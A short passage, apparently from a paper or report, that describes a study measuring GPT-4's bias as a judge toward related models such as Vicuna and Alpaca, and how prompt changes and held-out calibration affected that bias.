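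Human labels can separate the two kinds of agreement. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They took the share of the related model's losses that GPT-4 wrongly counted as wins, and subtracted the share of its wins that GPT-4 wrongly counted as losses. If GPT-4 merely had the same aims as the human labellers, its mistakes should have fallen about equally on both sides. Instead the difference was 17.8 points in favour of the related models. (It could partly reflect a general taste, such as one for length, that those models happen to satisfy.)

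Changing the judge's prompt left the difference at 18.3 points. Adjusting the judge's verdicts using a separate held-out set reduced it to 7.3 points.
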